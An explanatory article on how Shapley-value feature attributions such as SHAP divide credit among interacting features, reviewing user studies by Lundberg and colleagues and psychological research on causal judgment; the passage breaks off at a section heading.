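# How people perceive feature interactions and effects differently, and what this means for feature-attribution explanations

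## Feature effects, interactions and the explanations that report them

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called *features*, into a prediction. For example, it may take a patient's age and blood pressure and return a risk of heart disease. Many models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so researchers have developed methods that explain single predictions after the model has made them. One of the most common types of explanation is a *feature attribution*, a list that gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction.

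In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count dozens of attribution methods from the last decade. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is among the most widely used. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) say it spread because it is easy to use and works with any model. In one of their examples, a doctor receives a prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, with a score of −0.22 beside the patient's age. This means, roughly, that the patient's age lowered the prediction by 0.22.

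A feature's attribution score is easy to interpret when every feature acts separately. When features act jointly, there are several defensible ways to divide the credit among them, and these give different scores. People who see the same score may then interpret it differently.

### Effects and interactions

A *feature effect* is the change in a model's output when a feature changes or becomes known. Every effect is relative to a starting point, so "high blood pressure adds two points" is incomplete without the blood pressure and the patient used for comparison.

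A *feature interaction* occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the example of "not good" in a film review, where "good" usually makes a review more favourable but "not" reverses that effect. They formally define two features as interacting when the output cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. The product of two features is therefore an interaction, as is the sine of their sum.

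The idea is much older than machine learning. As Tsang and colleagues recount, John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran experiments that tested every combination of treatments at the Rothamsted agricultural station in the 19th century. In 1926 Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs could yield information about interactions, when many researchers thought it best to investigate one question at a time.

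Such interactions are common in models of real data. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict deaths among participants in a US health survey. A systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg raised the logarithm of the predicted risk by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the person. Age accounted for most of this variation, and high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

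### One patient, three answers

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the difficulty with a small model that computes a "sickness score" from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 for a patient with only one symptom, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. A second symptom lowers the score, which is medically odd, but the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

A patient with both symptoms scores 2, and a healthy patient scores 0. How much did the cough contribute to the difference?

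One way to measure the cough's effect is to give the healthy patient only a cough. The score rises from 0 to 5, so the cough's *alone effect* is +5. Another way is to add the cough last, to a patient who already has a fever. The score falls from 5 to 2, so the *left-out effect* is 2 − 5 = −3. The third way is to average over the orders in which the symptoms could arrive. The cough either comes first and adds 5 or comes second and subtracts 3, so its average effect, called the *Shapley value*, is (5 − 3)/2 = +1. The rule treats the two symptoms alike, so the fever has the same three values.

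A doctor who wants to know what a cough does to an otherwise healthy person needs the +5. A doctor who wants to know what happens if this patient's cough clears up while the fever stays needs the −3, because the score will go up by 3. Someone who has to divide the patient's 2 points between the symptoms, giving equal shares to symptoms that contribute equally, needs the +1. All three values are calculated correctly, but they differ in size, and the −3 has the opposite sign from the other two.

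The alone and left-out effects go by several names. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021), which divides an investment fund's results among the elements of its strategy, calls them one-at-a-time and leave-one-out attribution. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) calls them standalone and in-context effects. Neural network researchers often compute the left-out effect by setting one input to zero and recording the change in the output, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) calls occlusion.

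The interaction can also be calculated. Fever and cough each add 5 on their own, so someone who added these effects would expect a score of 10. The interaction is the difference between the actual score, 2, and that expected score: 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Oh defines it as the left-out effect minus the alone effect, which gives the same figure: −3 − 5 = −8.

A common convention, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) follows, treats a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. "Redundancy" is too mild here, because if the second symptom merely added nothing, the patient with both would score 5 and the interaction would be −5. The remaining −3 arises because the second symptom lowers the score. Oh sorts features by their behaviour under six labels. He calls a feature "reversed" when its alone and left-out effects have opposite signs, as they do for both symptoms here.

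Now compare a score in which each symptom simply adds one point, whatever else the patient has.

| | Sickness score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| One symptom | 5 | 1 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Alone effect of cough | +5 | +1 |
| Left-out effect of cough | −3 | +1 |
| Shapley value of cough | +1 | +1 |
| Interaction | −8 | 0 |

With the additive score, the answer to each question about the cough is always +1. Moehle and colleagues call this the easy, or even trivial, case of attribution. But for a patient with both symptoms, the two models have the same Shapley values: fever +1, cough +1, total 2. A reader who has only this explanation cannot tell whether a cough adds one point to everybody's score, or adds five to some scores and subtracts three from others.

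The coincidence also occurs in models of real data. Oh collected pairs of features from such models whose SHAP values had the same sign and were within 10 per cent of each other. In 45 to 57 per cent of these pairs, his labels for the two features differed. The comparison left out features with no relevant effect and those with uncertain labels, together about three quarters of the total, so the percentages describe only the clearer cases.

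### How the Shapley value divides the credit

Most people who see a feature attribution see an *additive attribution*, whose scores sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The *baseline* is the reference output, or the background data, against which the method measures each contribution. In the example, the baseline is the healthy patient's score of 0, so the scores for fever and cough must sum to 2.

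The alone effects fail this test, since 5 + 5 = 10, and so do the left-out effects, since −3 − 3 = −6. Moehle and colleagues show the same failure with two features, either of which is enough for the full result of 1. The alone effects then sum to 2 and the left-out effects to 0. Adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes gives the correct sum. For the sickness score, fever gets +5 and cough −3 if fever is added first, and the reverse if cough is. But the two symptoms have identical roles, and they get different scores only because of the order in which they were added.

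Averaging over all possible queues removes the dependence on order, and that is the whole idea of the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to single predictions in 2010, with the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature *i* among *n* features is

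φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The output when only the features in S are present is v(S), so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

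Suppose we add a third symptom, headache, that never changes the model's score. The cough can now join four sets. It adds 5 when no other symptom is present (weight 1/3) and when only the headache is present (weight 1/6). It subtracts 3 when only the fever is present (weight 1/6) and when both fever and headache are present (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is still 5 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/2 = +1, and the headache gets 0.

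The usual defence of the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the quantity being divided. Features that play interchangeable roles must get equal scores. A feature that never changes the output must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. Given these axioms and the baseline, the cough's score has to be +1. Lundberg and Lee proved a version of this result for additive attributions, using a different set of axioms. The distinctive one is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

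*WeightedSHAP* (2022), which proposes a different weighting of the same marginal changes, argues that the Shapley axioms come from economics and do not carry over intuitively to explaining predictions. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, points out that the task in a game is to divide a payoff among the players, whereas someone studying a model wants to know how the players affect the payoff. In the sickness score example, +1 is a fair share of 2 for the cough, but no patient's score changes by one point when a cough appears.

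The textbook's example comes from a model of survival on the Titanic. For an eight-year-old boy travelling first class, the contributions of fare and travel class were positive in some orders and negative in others. Their Shapley values, +0.014 for fare and +0.025 for class, average these positive and negative contributions. The chapter advises interpreting the values with caution because fare and class interact, which makes it wrong to separate their effects. The boy's age raised his predicted chance of survival in every order, so its value of +0.25 is a much safer guide to its effect in the model.

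### Reporting the interaction separately

One remedy is to show interactions next to individual effects, as Lundberg and colleagues proposed with *SHAP interaction values*. For each pair of features, the method averages their interaction over the sets of other features that might be present and assigns half of the result to each feature in the pair. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its halves of these interactions.

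For the sickness score, the interaction is −8, which is split equally between fever and cough, −4 each. The main effect of cough is its Shapley value minus its half of the interaction, 1 − (−4) = 5, and the same holds for fever. The full explanation has four entries, two main effects of +5 and two interaction halves of −4, which sum to the prediction of 2. For the additive score, the entries are +1, +1, 0 and 0, so the full explanation distinguishes the two models even though their Shapley values are the same.

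A reader still has to know whether a report halves the interaction values, which is only a convention. *TN-SHAP-G* defines the same index without dividing by two, so one report may show −4 where another shows −8. The number of entries also grows quickly. Ten features have ten Shapley values but form 45 pairs, and interactions can involve three or more features at once.

*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, by the developers of the shapiq software package for computing these interactions, gives the example of a model that predicts a price of $454,000 for a house near San Francisco. Ordinary Shapley values give positive credit to both longitude and latitude. When their interaction is listed separately, longitude keeps a large contribution because it reflects closeness to the ocean, but latitude's own contribution vanishes. Latitude mattered only in combination with longitude,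 to place the house near the city. The developers concede that explanations become harder to interpret as they include more interactions.

### The choice of baseline

Every number so far depends on comparing the patient with a healthy person. Suppose the comparison is instead with a patient who has a fever but no cough, and whose score is 5. Both patients have a fever, so the fever gets 0 and the cough gets −3. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit against a baseline of zeros, but the second gets all of it if the baseline already contains the first. Both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

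SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it usually starts from an average, the expected output when no features are known. In a population where the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 3. For a person known only to have a cough, the expected score is 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. Learning of the cough first therefore adds 0.5. Learning of it after the fever lowers the expected score from 3.5 to 2, a change of −1.5. The Shapley value of the cough is the average of these two changes, −0.5. The same method has now produced +1, −3 and −0.5 for the same model and patient.

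So the +1 depends on a particular population as much as on the model. When Lundberg and colleagues later compared explanation methods with people's judgments of other sickness scores, they used a healthy population as the reference. That is a natural choice in medicine, but many features have no such obvious baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the choice of baseline heavily influences the attributions, that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear, and that a neutral baseline may not exist.

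Correlated features also complicate the computation of v(S), which requires defining what it means for a feature to be absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares three definitions. If fever and cough nearly always occur together in the data, a method can replace the cough value without regard to the fever, but it then evaluates combinations of symptoms that patients rarely have. It can instead fill in whatever usually accompanies a fever, but this attributes part of the cough's effect to the fever. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

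### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes which changes to the input would have changed the model's output. Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank's system that refuses an applicant a loan. The explanation is that she would receive the loan if she raised her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000.

For the patient with fever and cough, one counterfactual explanation is "without the cough, the score would be 5". This expresses the left-out effect in words, and it improves on the number −3 because it includes the comparison, so readers don't have to guess the baseline. But readers cannot learn from it that the same cough would raise a healthy person's score by 5, or that the fever has exactly the same role as the cough. They could therefore wrongly conclude that coughing is also protective for patients without a fever.

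Other counterfactual explanations of the same prediction are equally true, such as "without the fever, the score would be 5" and "without either symptom, the score would be 0". They leave very different impressions. The last makes the symptoms look harmful, and it is the only one useful to a person who wants to lower the score. But it requires a larger change, and methods for generating counterfactuals generally look for a case close to the original. The choice of counterfactual therefore influences what the reader believes about the interaction, much as the choice of baseline does for an attribution.

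### What a reader may take "+1 for cough" to mean

Readers of an attribution rarely have the model's rule to consult. They see a bar or a number, such as "+1 for cough", and perhaps a total. One reader may think that a cough alone adds 1 point to a patient's score, when it adds 5. Another may think that removing the cough would lower the score from 2 to 1, when it would raise it to 5. Both have misunderstood the number, which the method defines as the cough's share of the total, averaged over the orders in which symptoms can be added and measured from a healthy patient.

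Günther and colleagues expect professionals to make mistakes of this kind too. A doctor who sees that SHAP values for age are higher among older patients may conclude that a given patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. That inference is sound for an additive model but can fail for any other. Earlier work had already proved more general limits on what can be inferred from such scores about complex models.

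None of this shows which of these quantities readers take "+1 for cough" to be, or whether they all read it the same way. Lundberg and Lee gave people the rule for the sickness score, asked them to divide the 2 points between the symptoms, and found that their answers agreed well with the Shapley values. But dividing the points when you know the rule is a different task from interpreting a division that a computer has already made.

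## The view that people agree on credit and Shapley values match it

The developers of SHAP defend the Shapley value on two grounds. First, it is provably the only way to divide the credit that satisfies the axioms. Second, they claim that people who understand a simple model divide the credit the same way without knowing the axioms. The evidence for the second claim comes from three user studies that Scott Lundberg and his colleagues at the University of Washington published between 2017 and 2019.

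Lundberg and Lee start from the idea that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, and it is hard to tell whether the stand-in is good. Small models offer a way to check, because people can fully understand a rule about two symptoms. On this view, a good explanation of such a rule should be "consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model". A method that gives strange results for two symptoms is hard to trust with two hundred features, where nobody would notice that the results were strange.

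The two grounds also support each other. Axioms that look harmless can still lead to results that people find absurd, and a programmer cannot work out from people's intuitions what to compute for a model with hundreds of features. Both problems are less worrying if people who have never heard of the axioms arrive at the same numbers that the axioms imply. Lundberg and Lee present their user study in this spirit, as a way to validate the importance of their theorem.

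### Symptoms with equal roles

In Lundberg and Lee's 2017 study, 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, divided the sickness score. Their most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values of +1 each than with the results of other methods. One of these was LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the complex model's behaviour around a single prediction.

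The second study used a decision tree, a model that makes predictions by following a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 Mechanical Turk workers a tree for the risk of a disease. The risk was 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and almost 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, so the researchers told participants that the risk for a patient with both symptoms had risen from 20 to 80. They then asked participants to divide the 60 points between fever and cough as they saw fit.

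Learning of one symptom raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning of the other raises it from 40 to 80. Each symptom adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 30, the average. The alternative was the Saabas method, an earlier heuristic for decision trees that considers only the order in which the tree tests the features. This tree tests for fever first, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. More participants chose the equal division, 30 each, than any other.

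In the third and largest study, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 English-speaking people in the United States to allocate blame for sickness scores in four small models. In every model, fever and cough each added 2 points and headache had no effect. SUM added nothing else. AND added 6 more points if the patient had both fever and cough, OR added 6 for at least one of them, and XOR ("exclusive or") added 6 for exactly one. The participants never saw these names. They judged three patients for each model, twelve cases in all. The table gives the scores, with the Shapley split between fever and cough in brackets.

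| Model | Headache only | Cough and headache | Fever, cough and headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0 | 2 (0, 2) | 4 (2, 2) |
| AND | 0 | 2 (0, 2) | 10 (5, 5) |
| OR | 0 | 8 (0, 8) | 10 (5, 5) |
| XOR | 0 | 8 (0, 8) | 4 (2, 2) |

The researchers took the most popular allocation in each case as the human consensus, and all the methods based on Shapley values agreed with it almost perfectly in all twelve cases. The Saabas method failed to match the consensus in three of the four cases with both symptoms. In AND, for example, it gives 2 points to the symptom that comes first in the tree and 8 to the other, while people most often gave 5 to each.

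The preprint describes the OR model incorrectly, which could confuse anyone who tries to repeat the study. It defines OR as adding 6 points when the patient has one symptom but not both, which is the definition of XOR. The results show that participants must have judged a true OR. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas allocation would be (8, 2) under a true OR, which differs from the consensus of (5, 5) by 3 + 3 = 6 points. Under XOR, it would be (8, −4), which differs from the consensus of (2, 2) by 6 + 6 = 12 points. The reported differences closely match these values, at 5.99 for OR and 11.98 for XOR.

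The twelve matches out of twelve are only weak support for the Shapley value, because a participant who shared the points equally among the symptoms that mattered would match it every time. In four of the cases the score is 0, so there are no points to share. In another four, the patient has only one symptom that the model uses, so that symptom gets all the points. In the last four, fever and cough have interchangeable roles, so each gets half. Equal sharing also gives +1 and +1 for the original sickness score, and 30 and 30 for the disease risk.

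The cases test whether people follow two of the axioms, which give equal credit to features with equal roles and no credit to a feature that never matters. The instruction to divide the score more or less imposes a third, that the credits sum to the total, although participants in the 2018 and 2019 studies could enter any numbers they liked. The cases don't test the fourth axiom, which concerns models that are sums of other models. But many rules satisfy the first three axioms, and the fourth (or the consistency requirement that Lundberg and Lee use) is needed to single out the Shapley value.

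The results do count against the Saabas method, which can give one of two symptoms with the same role four times as much credit because of its place in the tree. That is hard to defend, and most people apparently don't divide credit that way. The user studies are good evidence that an attribution method should give equal credit to features with the same role, but much weaker evidence about features with unequal roles, which are the usual case in real models.

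The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues contains a suitable unequal case, a second tree in which a cough adds 10 points of risk on top of the joint effect of fever and cough. A patient with both symptoms has a risk of 90, compared with an average of 25. The Shapley values divide the 65-point difference into 30 for fever and 35 for cough. The Saabas method gives fever 40 and cough 25, although cough matters more in this model. The paper uses the example to show that the Saabas method is inconsistent, but the user study covered only the first tree.

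### The prize set by the best score

Only one of the fifteen questions in the three studies involved contributors of unequal strength. It came from the other half of the 2017 study, in which Lundberg and Lee had 52 people read a short story about three men and divide the men's quiz winnings among them. The winnings depended on the best score among the three. The first man got 5 questions right, the second 4 and the third none, so they won $5.

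The story was meant to address a problem with DeepLIFT, a method that explains a neural network's output by comparing it with the output for a reference input. Many networks contain steps that pass on only the largest of several inputs, and DeepLIFT had no settled way of dividing credit among those inputs.

The table shows how much each man raises the prize in every order of arrival. The last row gives the Shapley values.

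| Order of arrival (by score) | Man with 5 | Man with 4 | Man with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 5, 0, 4 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 0, 5, 4 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 4, 5, 0 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| 4, 0, 5 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| 0, 4, 5 | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| Average | $3 | $2 | $0 |

A shorter calculation gives the same result and may be closer to how a person would justify it. Either of the two better players could have won the first $4, so they share it equally. Only the best player could have won the fifth dollar, so he keeps it. The best player therefore gets $3, the second-best gets $2 and the third gets nothing.

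Other divisions are just as easy to justify. Judged by the left-out effect, the first man should get everything, because the group would have won $5 without the second man. The men might also share the prize equally because they played as a team. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other methods' results, so the typical participant seems to have rejected both of these divisions.

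This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because sharing equally among those who contributed would give the first two men $2.50 each. But a different rule of thumb, dividing the $5 in proportion to the scores, comes very close to the Shapley values. The first man gets 5/9, or $2.78, and the second gets 4/9, or $2.22, which round to $3 and $2. This rule is familiar, and it doesn't require thinking about what each man would have added to each possible group.

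With scores of 5 and 4, an answer of $3 and $2 fits both Shapley values and proportional division. Scores of 12, 4 and 0 with a $12 prize would have distinguished the two rules, because the Shapley values would be $10, $2 and $0, while proportional division would give $9, $3 and $0.

### The most common answer and agreement

The claim that people agree on credit needs evidence about how much their answers varied. For both of the 2017 questions, however, Lundberg and Lee plot only the most common answer, which can come from a minority. If 12 of 33 people divide a score 5 and 5, and the other 21 spread their answers over several other divisions, the most common answer is 5 and 5 even though almost two thirds gave a different one.

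In the 2019 study, Lundberg and colleagues used the most popular allocation as the "ground truth" and measured each method's error as the sum of the absolute differences from it. Disagreement among the participants cannot affect this measure, so a method that matches the most popular allocation has zero error whether all 33 people chose it or only the largest of many small groups did. The twelve results are also less independent than they look, because the same 33 people answered all the questions. Anyone who settled on equal sharing at the start could have applied it throughout.

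The 2018 study shows the variation more clearly. Lundberg and colleagues plotted the range of answers to the question about the 60 points and described two minorities. Some participants gave more credit to fever, the first feature in the tree, and a smaller number gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. So people did not all divide the credit the same way, even though the model was simple and the two symptoms had identical roles in it.

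The layout of the tree could have influenced both minorities' answers, so they should not be dismissed as misunderstandings of the task. Participants saw the tree with fever at the top. Anyone who followed the patient's path from there would see the expected risk rise from 20 to 40 with the fever and from 40 to 80 with the cough, so an answer of 20 and 40 correctly reports what each step added. Those who favoured fever may have thought that the first question in the tree must be the most important, which is less defensible but understandable. Repeating the study with cough at the top would show whether the layout influenced the answers.

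Reporting the average answer can hide disagreement. Imagine that 18 of 34 people divide the 60 points equally, 8 give fever 40 and cough 20, and 8 do the reverse. The average and the most common answer are both 30 and 30, which exactly match the Shapley values, but 16 people gave a different answer. A more informative test would compare the method's allocation with each participant's answer, and the participants' answers with one another. If those answers differ a lot, no single set of scores can match them all, and a method can at best match the largest group.

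The samples were small, between 30 and 52 people per question, and all three studies came from the research group that was developing the method being tested. This is normal for early research, but an independent replication would be valuable, especially one that used unequal features and published all the answers. It is unclear whether anyone has done one.

### Credit for a symptom the patient does not have

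Whether the Shapley values match the consensus also depends on the baseline. In the 2019 study, Lundberg and colleagues used a healthy population, which has a score of 0. This suits the task because the participants were allocating the whole score. With this baseline, the Shapley values for the OR patient with a cough but no fever give all 8 points to the cough.

The Shapley values change when the patient is compared with an average population instead of a healthy baseline. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the average OR score is 6.5, and the patient's score of 8 is only 1.5 points higher. The cough now gets +3.25 and the absence of fever gets −1.75, because learning that a patient has no fever lowers the expected score. Participants in the 2019 study had to enter a number for the absent fever, and the most common answer was 0, which matches the healthy baseline.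 However, they were dividing the whole 8 points, not the 1.5-point difference from the average. None of the three studies asked people to explain how a patient who lacked a symptom differed from the average, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed with the −1.75.

SHAP's own tutorial *Explaining a simple OR function* acknowledges that this kind of result is open to dispute. Its model predicts that a person survives if they are young or female. For a young boy, measured against the training data, being young gets a positive score and not being female gets a negative one. The tutorial says one could argue that his sex should get a score of zero, because his youth is enough for the model to predict that he survives.

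Both answers have a clear rationale. Suppose again that the four groups are equally common, so that 75 per cent of people survive. If we first learn that the person is male, the expected survival rate drops to 50 per cent. If we already know that he is young, learning that he is male changes nothing. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −25 and 0 percentage points, which is −12.5. Someone who answers zero is using the left-out effect. People could reasonably give either answer, even though this is one of the simplest possible interactions.

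### Real cases

People who judge the credit in a real model don't know its rule, so they can only draw on what they know about the subject. *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine* (Lundberg, 2019) describes a system that warns anaesthesiologists of low blood oxygen during surgery. The importance of the system's features, averaged over many predictions, broadly matched a survey of prior expectations. Such averages can match expectations even if people would divide the credit for individual patients differently.

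Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied individual predictions in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They trained a model on data from two Portuguese secondary schools to predict whether students would pass mathematics, using 13 features such as age, absences and previous failures. Twenty university students in computer science or industrial engineering judged 20 cases in two groups, with ten cases per group. For each feature, the participants indicated how much, if at all, its value made the predicted outcome more or less likely.

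The researchers compared these judgments with the SHAP values using a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the features with the largest positive and negative contributions. Agreement varied by case, but the average correlation was above 0.20 in most cases and rarely far below zero. Weerts and colleagues describe a correlation above 0.20 as strong agreement, though that threshold is low given that 1 is perfect agreement. The match was much weaker than the near-perfect one in the small sickness models.

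The published averages don't show whether the students disagreed with one another or only with the SHAP values. An average correlation of 0.20 could mean that every student's judgments correlate with the SHAP values at 0.20, in which case the students may agree with one another. It could also mean that half the students are at 0.60 and the other half at −0.20, in which case they must disagree with one another. Only the second case would show that people perceive the effects of features differently.

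An attribution that doesn't match people's intuitions about a real case is also not necessarily wrong. In another part of the study, 102 students worked with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which they found counterintuitive. If the model did treat the capital gain that way, a faithful explanation had to show it. This is why Lundberg and Lee's standard refers to people who understand the model. If people rely on their knowledge of the world instead, an explanation that always matched their expectations would hide the model's mistakes.

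Weerts and colleagues expected an explanation's agreement with intuition to affect how well people used it. They asked 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, to decide whether the school model's positive predictions were correct. Showing the SHAP values made no significant difference to accuracy, and they found no sign that the effect depended on how well the values agreed with the earlier judgments. In the income task, accuracy was 61 per cent with SHAP values and 59 per cent without, close enough for the researchers to treat as equivalent. Attributions that agree with intuition therefore don't necessarily help people judge a prediction.

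The explanations did change what people paid attention to. For one student in the school data, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who had them. Seeing an attribution may therefore change which features people think matter, and researchers who ask people to rate a finished explanation could mistake this influence for prior agreement. Lundberg and his colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to divide the credit themselves.

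## The view that judgments of joint causes depend on the case and the person

Psychologists who study causal judgment usually describe an outcome with several causes and ask people how much one of the causes brought it about. Participants don't have to divide a fixed number of points among the causes, and they can answer that every cause mattered fully, or that one mattered and the others hardly did. They often know exactly how the causes combine, but they still rate some higher than others, and which ones they rate higher depends on the details of the case.

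In a common example, a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, but people say that the match caused it, partly because oxygen is always there and lit matches are rare. The credit-allocation studies with small sickness models could not have shown this effect, because they did not vary how common the symptoms were.

### A prize that depends on two draws

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of rarity with a casino game. A player draws one ball blindly from each of two boxes. In the *conjunctive* version, the player needs both a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right to win a dollar. In the *disjunctive* version, either ball is enough.

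Participants saw a picture showing how likely each draw was. The chances ranged from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, which made 100 combinations for each version of the game. Joe always drew both the green and the blue ball and won. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win. The conjunctive game had 999 participants and the disjunctive game had 1,013, and most of them rated five combinations.

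In the conjunctive game, participants rated the green ball higher as a cause when it was rarer, an effect known as *abnormal inflation*. They rated it lower when the blue ball was rarer. This is *supersession*, in which the rarity of one necessary event makes the other seem less of a cause. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, each extra ten percentage points in the chance of green lowered its rating by about 0.02, and each extra ten points in the chance of blue raised green's rating by about 0.03.

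Certainty affected ratings more than the other conditions suggested it would. When Joe was certain to draw a green ball, participants gave it an average rating of 0.27, compared with an expected 0.41 to 0.44. When he was certain to draw a blue ball, they gave the green ball 0.70, compared with an expected 0.53 to 0.55. With blue certain, the chance of drawing green made no difference to the green ball's rating unless green was certain too, in which case the rating dropped sharply. With green certain, the chance of drawing blue made no clear difference.

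In the disjunctive game, the effect of the green ball's own probability reversed. Participants rated it higher when it was more common, which psychologists call abnormal deflation. They rated it slightly lower when blue was more common, although Morris and colleagues advise caution about this effect, which came mostly from games where blue was certain. (A summary table in their paper has the effects of the blue ball's probability the wrong way round in both games. The text and the regression results agree with each other.)

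O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, repeated the experiment with six stories, half of which ended badly for the main character. They analysed the answers of 2,902 people and found the same four trends, so the reversal is not limited to one casino game.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe have a theory that would explain the reversal. They propose that people judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone, and that likely alternatives come to mind more often. People therefore mostly imagine a rare cause as absent and check whether the outcome needed it. They mostly imagine a common cause as present and check whether it would have been enough by itself. A cause that passes the check gets a high rating. Morris and colleagues turned a simplified version of this theory into a formula. Its predictions correlated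 with the average ratings at 0.73 in the conjunctive game and 0.64 in the disjunctive game, though it failed to predict several of the effects of certainty.

### The same game scored with Shapley values

Morris and colleagues did not compare their ratings with Shapley values. The comparison below is new, calculated from the rules of the game and the published results.

Let *p* be the chance of drawing green and *q* the chance of drawing blue, and let the output be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The baseline is the chance of winning before Joe draws, which corresponds to the average output that SHAP usually starts from. In the conjunctive game, this chance is *pq*. Learning first that Joe drew green raises it from *pq* to *q*. Learning this after learning that he drew blue raises it from *p* to 1. The Shapley value of the green ball is the average of the two changes:

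φ(green) = [(q − pq) + (1 − p)] / 2 = (1 − p)(1 + q) / 2

In the disjunctive game, the chance of winning starts at 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Learning first that Joe drew green raises it to 1. Learning this after the blue ball adds nothing, because he has already won:

φ(green) = [(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0] / 2 = (1 − p)(1 − q) / 2

| | Conjunctive: rating of green | Conjunctive: Shapley value | Disjunctive: rating of green | Disjunctive: Shapley value |
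|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green becomes more likely | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Blue becomes more likely | Rises | Rises | Falls slightly | Falls |
| Green becomes more likely while blue is certain | No change until green is certain too | Falls most steeply | No change | Stays at 0 |
| Blue becomes more likely while green is certain | No clear change | Stays at 0 | No change | Stays at 0 |

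In the conjunctive game, the Shapley value reproduces both abnormal inflation and supersession, but not their strength. It predicts the strongest inflation when blue is certain, but participants showed none there until green was certain too. Averaged over the 100 combinations, the green ball's own probability influences the Shapley value more than three times as much as the blue ball's does, but participants' ratings depended at least as much on the blue ball's probability as on the green ball's.

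The alone effect of the green ball, q(1 − p), gives the two probabilities more similar weight. Morris and colleagues tested this formula, under another name, as a measure of how much a cause raises the probability of an outcome. It correlated with the conjunctive ratings (0.73) as strongly as the formula based on Icard's theory did.

In the disjunctive game, the Shapley value changes in the wrong direction as green becomes more likely. O'Neill and colleagues tested a model that equals (1 − p)(1 − q) in this case, which is twice the Shapley value, so the two correlate equally with any set of ratings. The model's correlation with people's ratings was −0.04, so Shapley values would not have helped predict how people rated a cause when either cause was enough.

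Using a different baseline does not solve the problem. If the baseline is a game in which Joe draws neither ball, the green ball's Shapley value is 1/2 in both versions regardless of the probabilities, but the ratings changed with the probabilities in both versions.

The disjunctive formula also treats *p* and *q* alike, so it always gives equal credit to two causes that are each sufficient, even if one is much rarer than the other. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg describe an experiment in which people did not see such causes as equal. Participants watched two balls roll towards a third. One had an 80 per cent chance of getting past a barrier, and the other had a 20 per cent chance. Both got past, and the third ball went through a gate.

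When the third ball needed both hits, participants chose the unlikely ball as the better explanation. That ball also has the higher Shapley value, 0.72 compared with 0.12 for the likely ball. When one hit was enough, participants chose the likely ball, even though both balls have the same Shapley value, 0.08.

### What the averages hide

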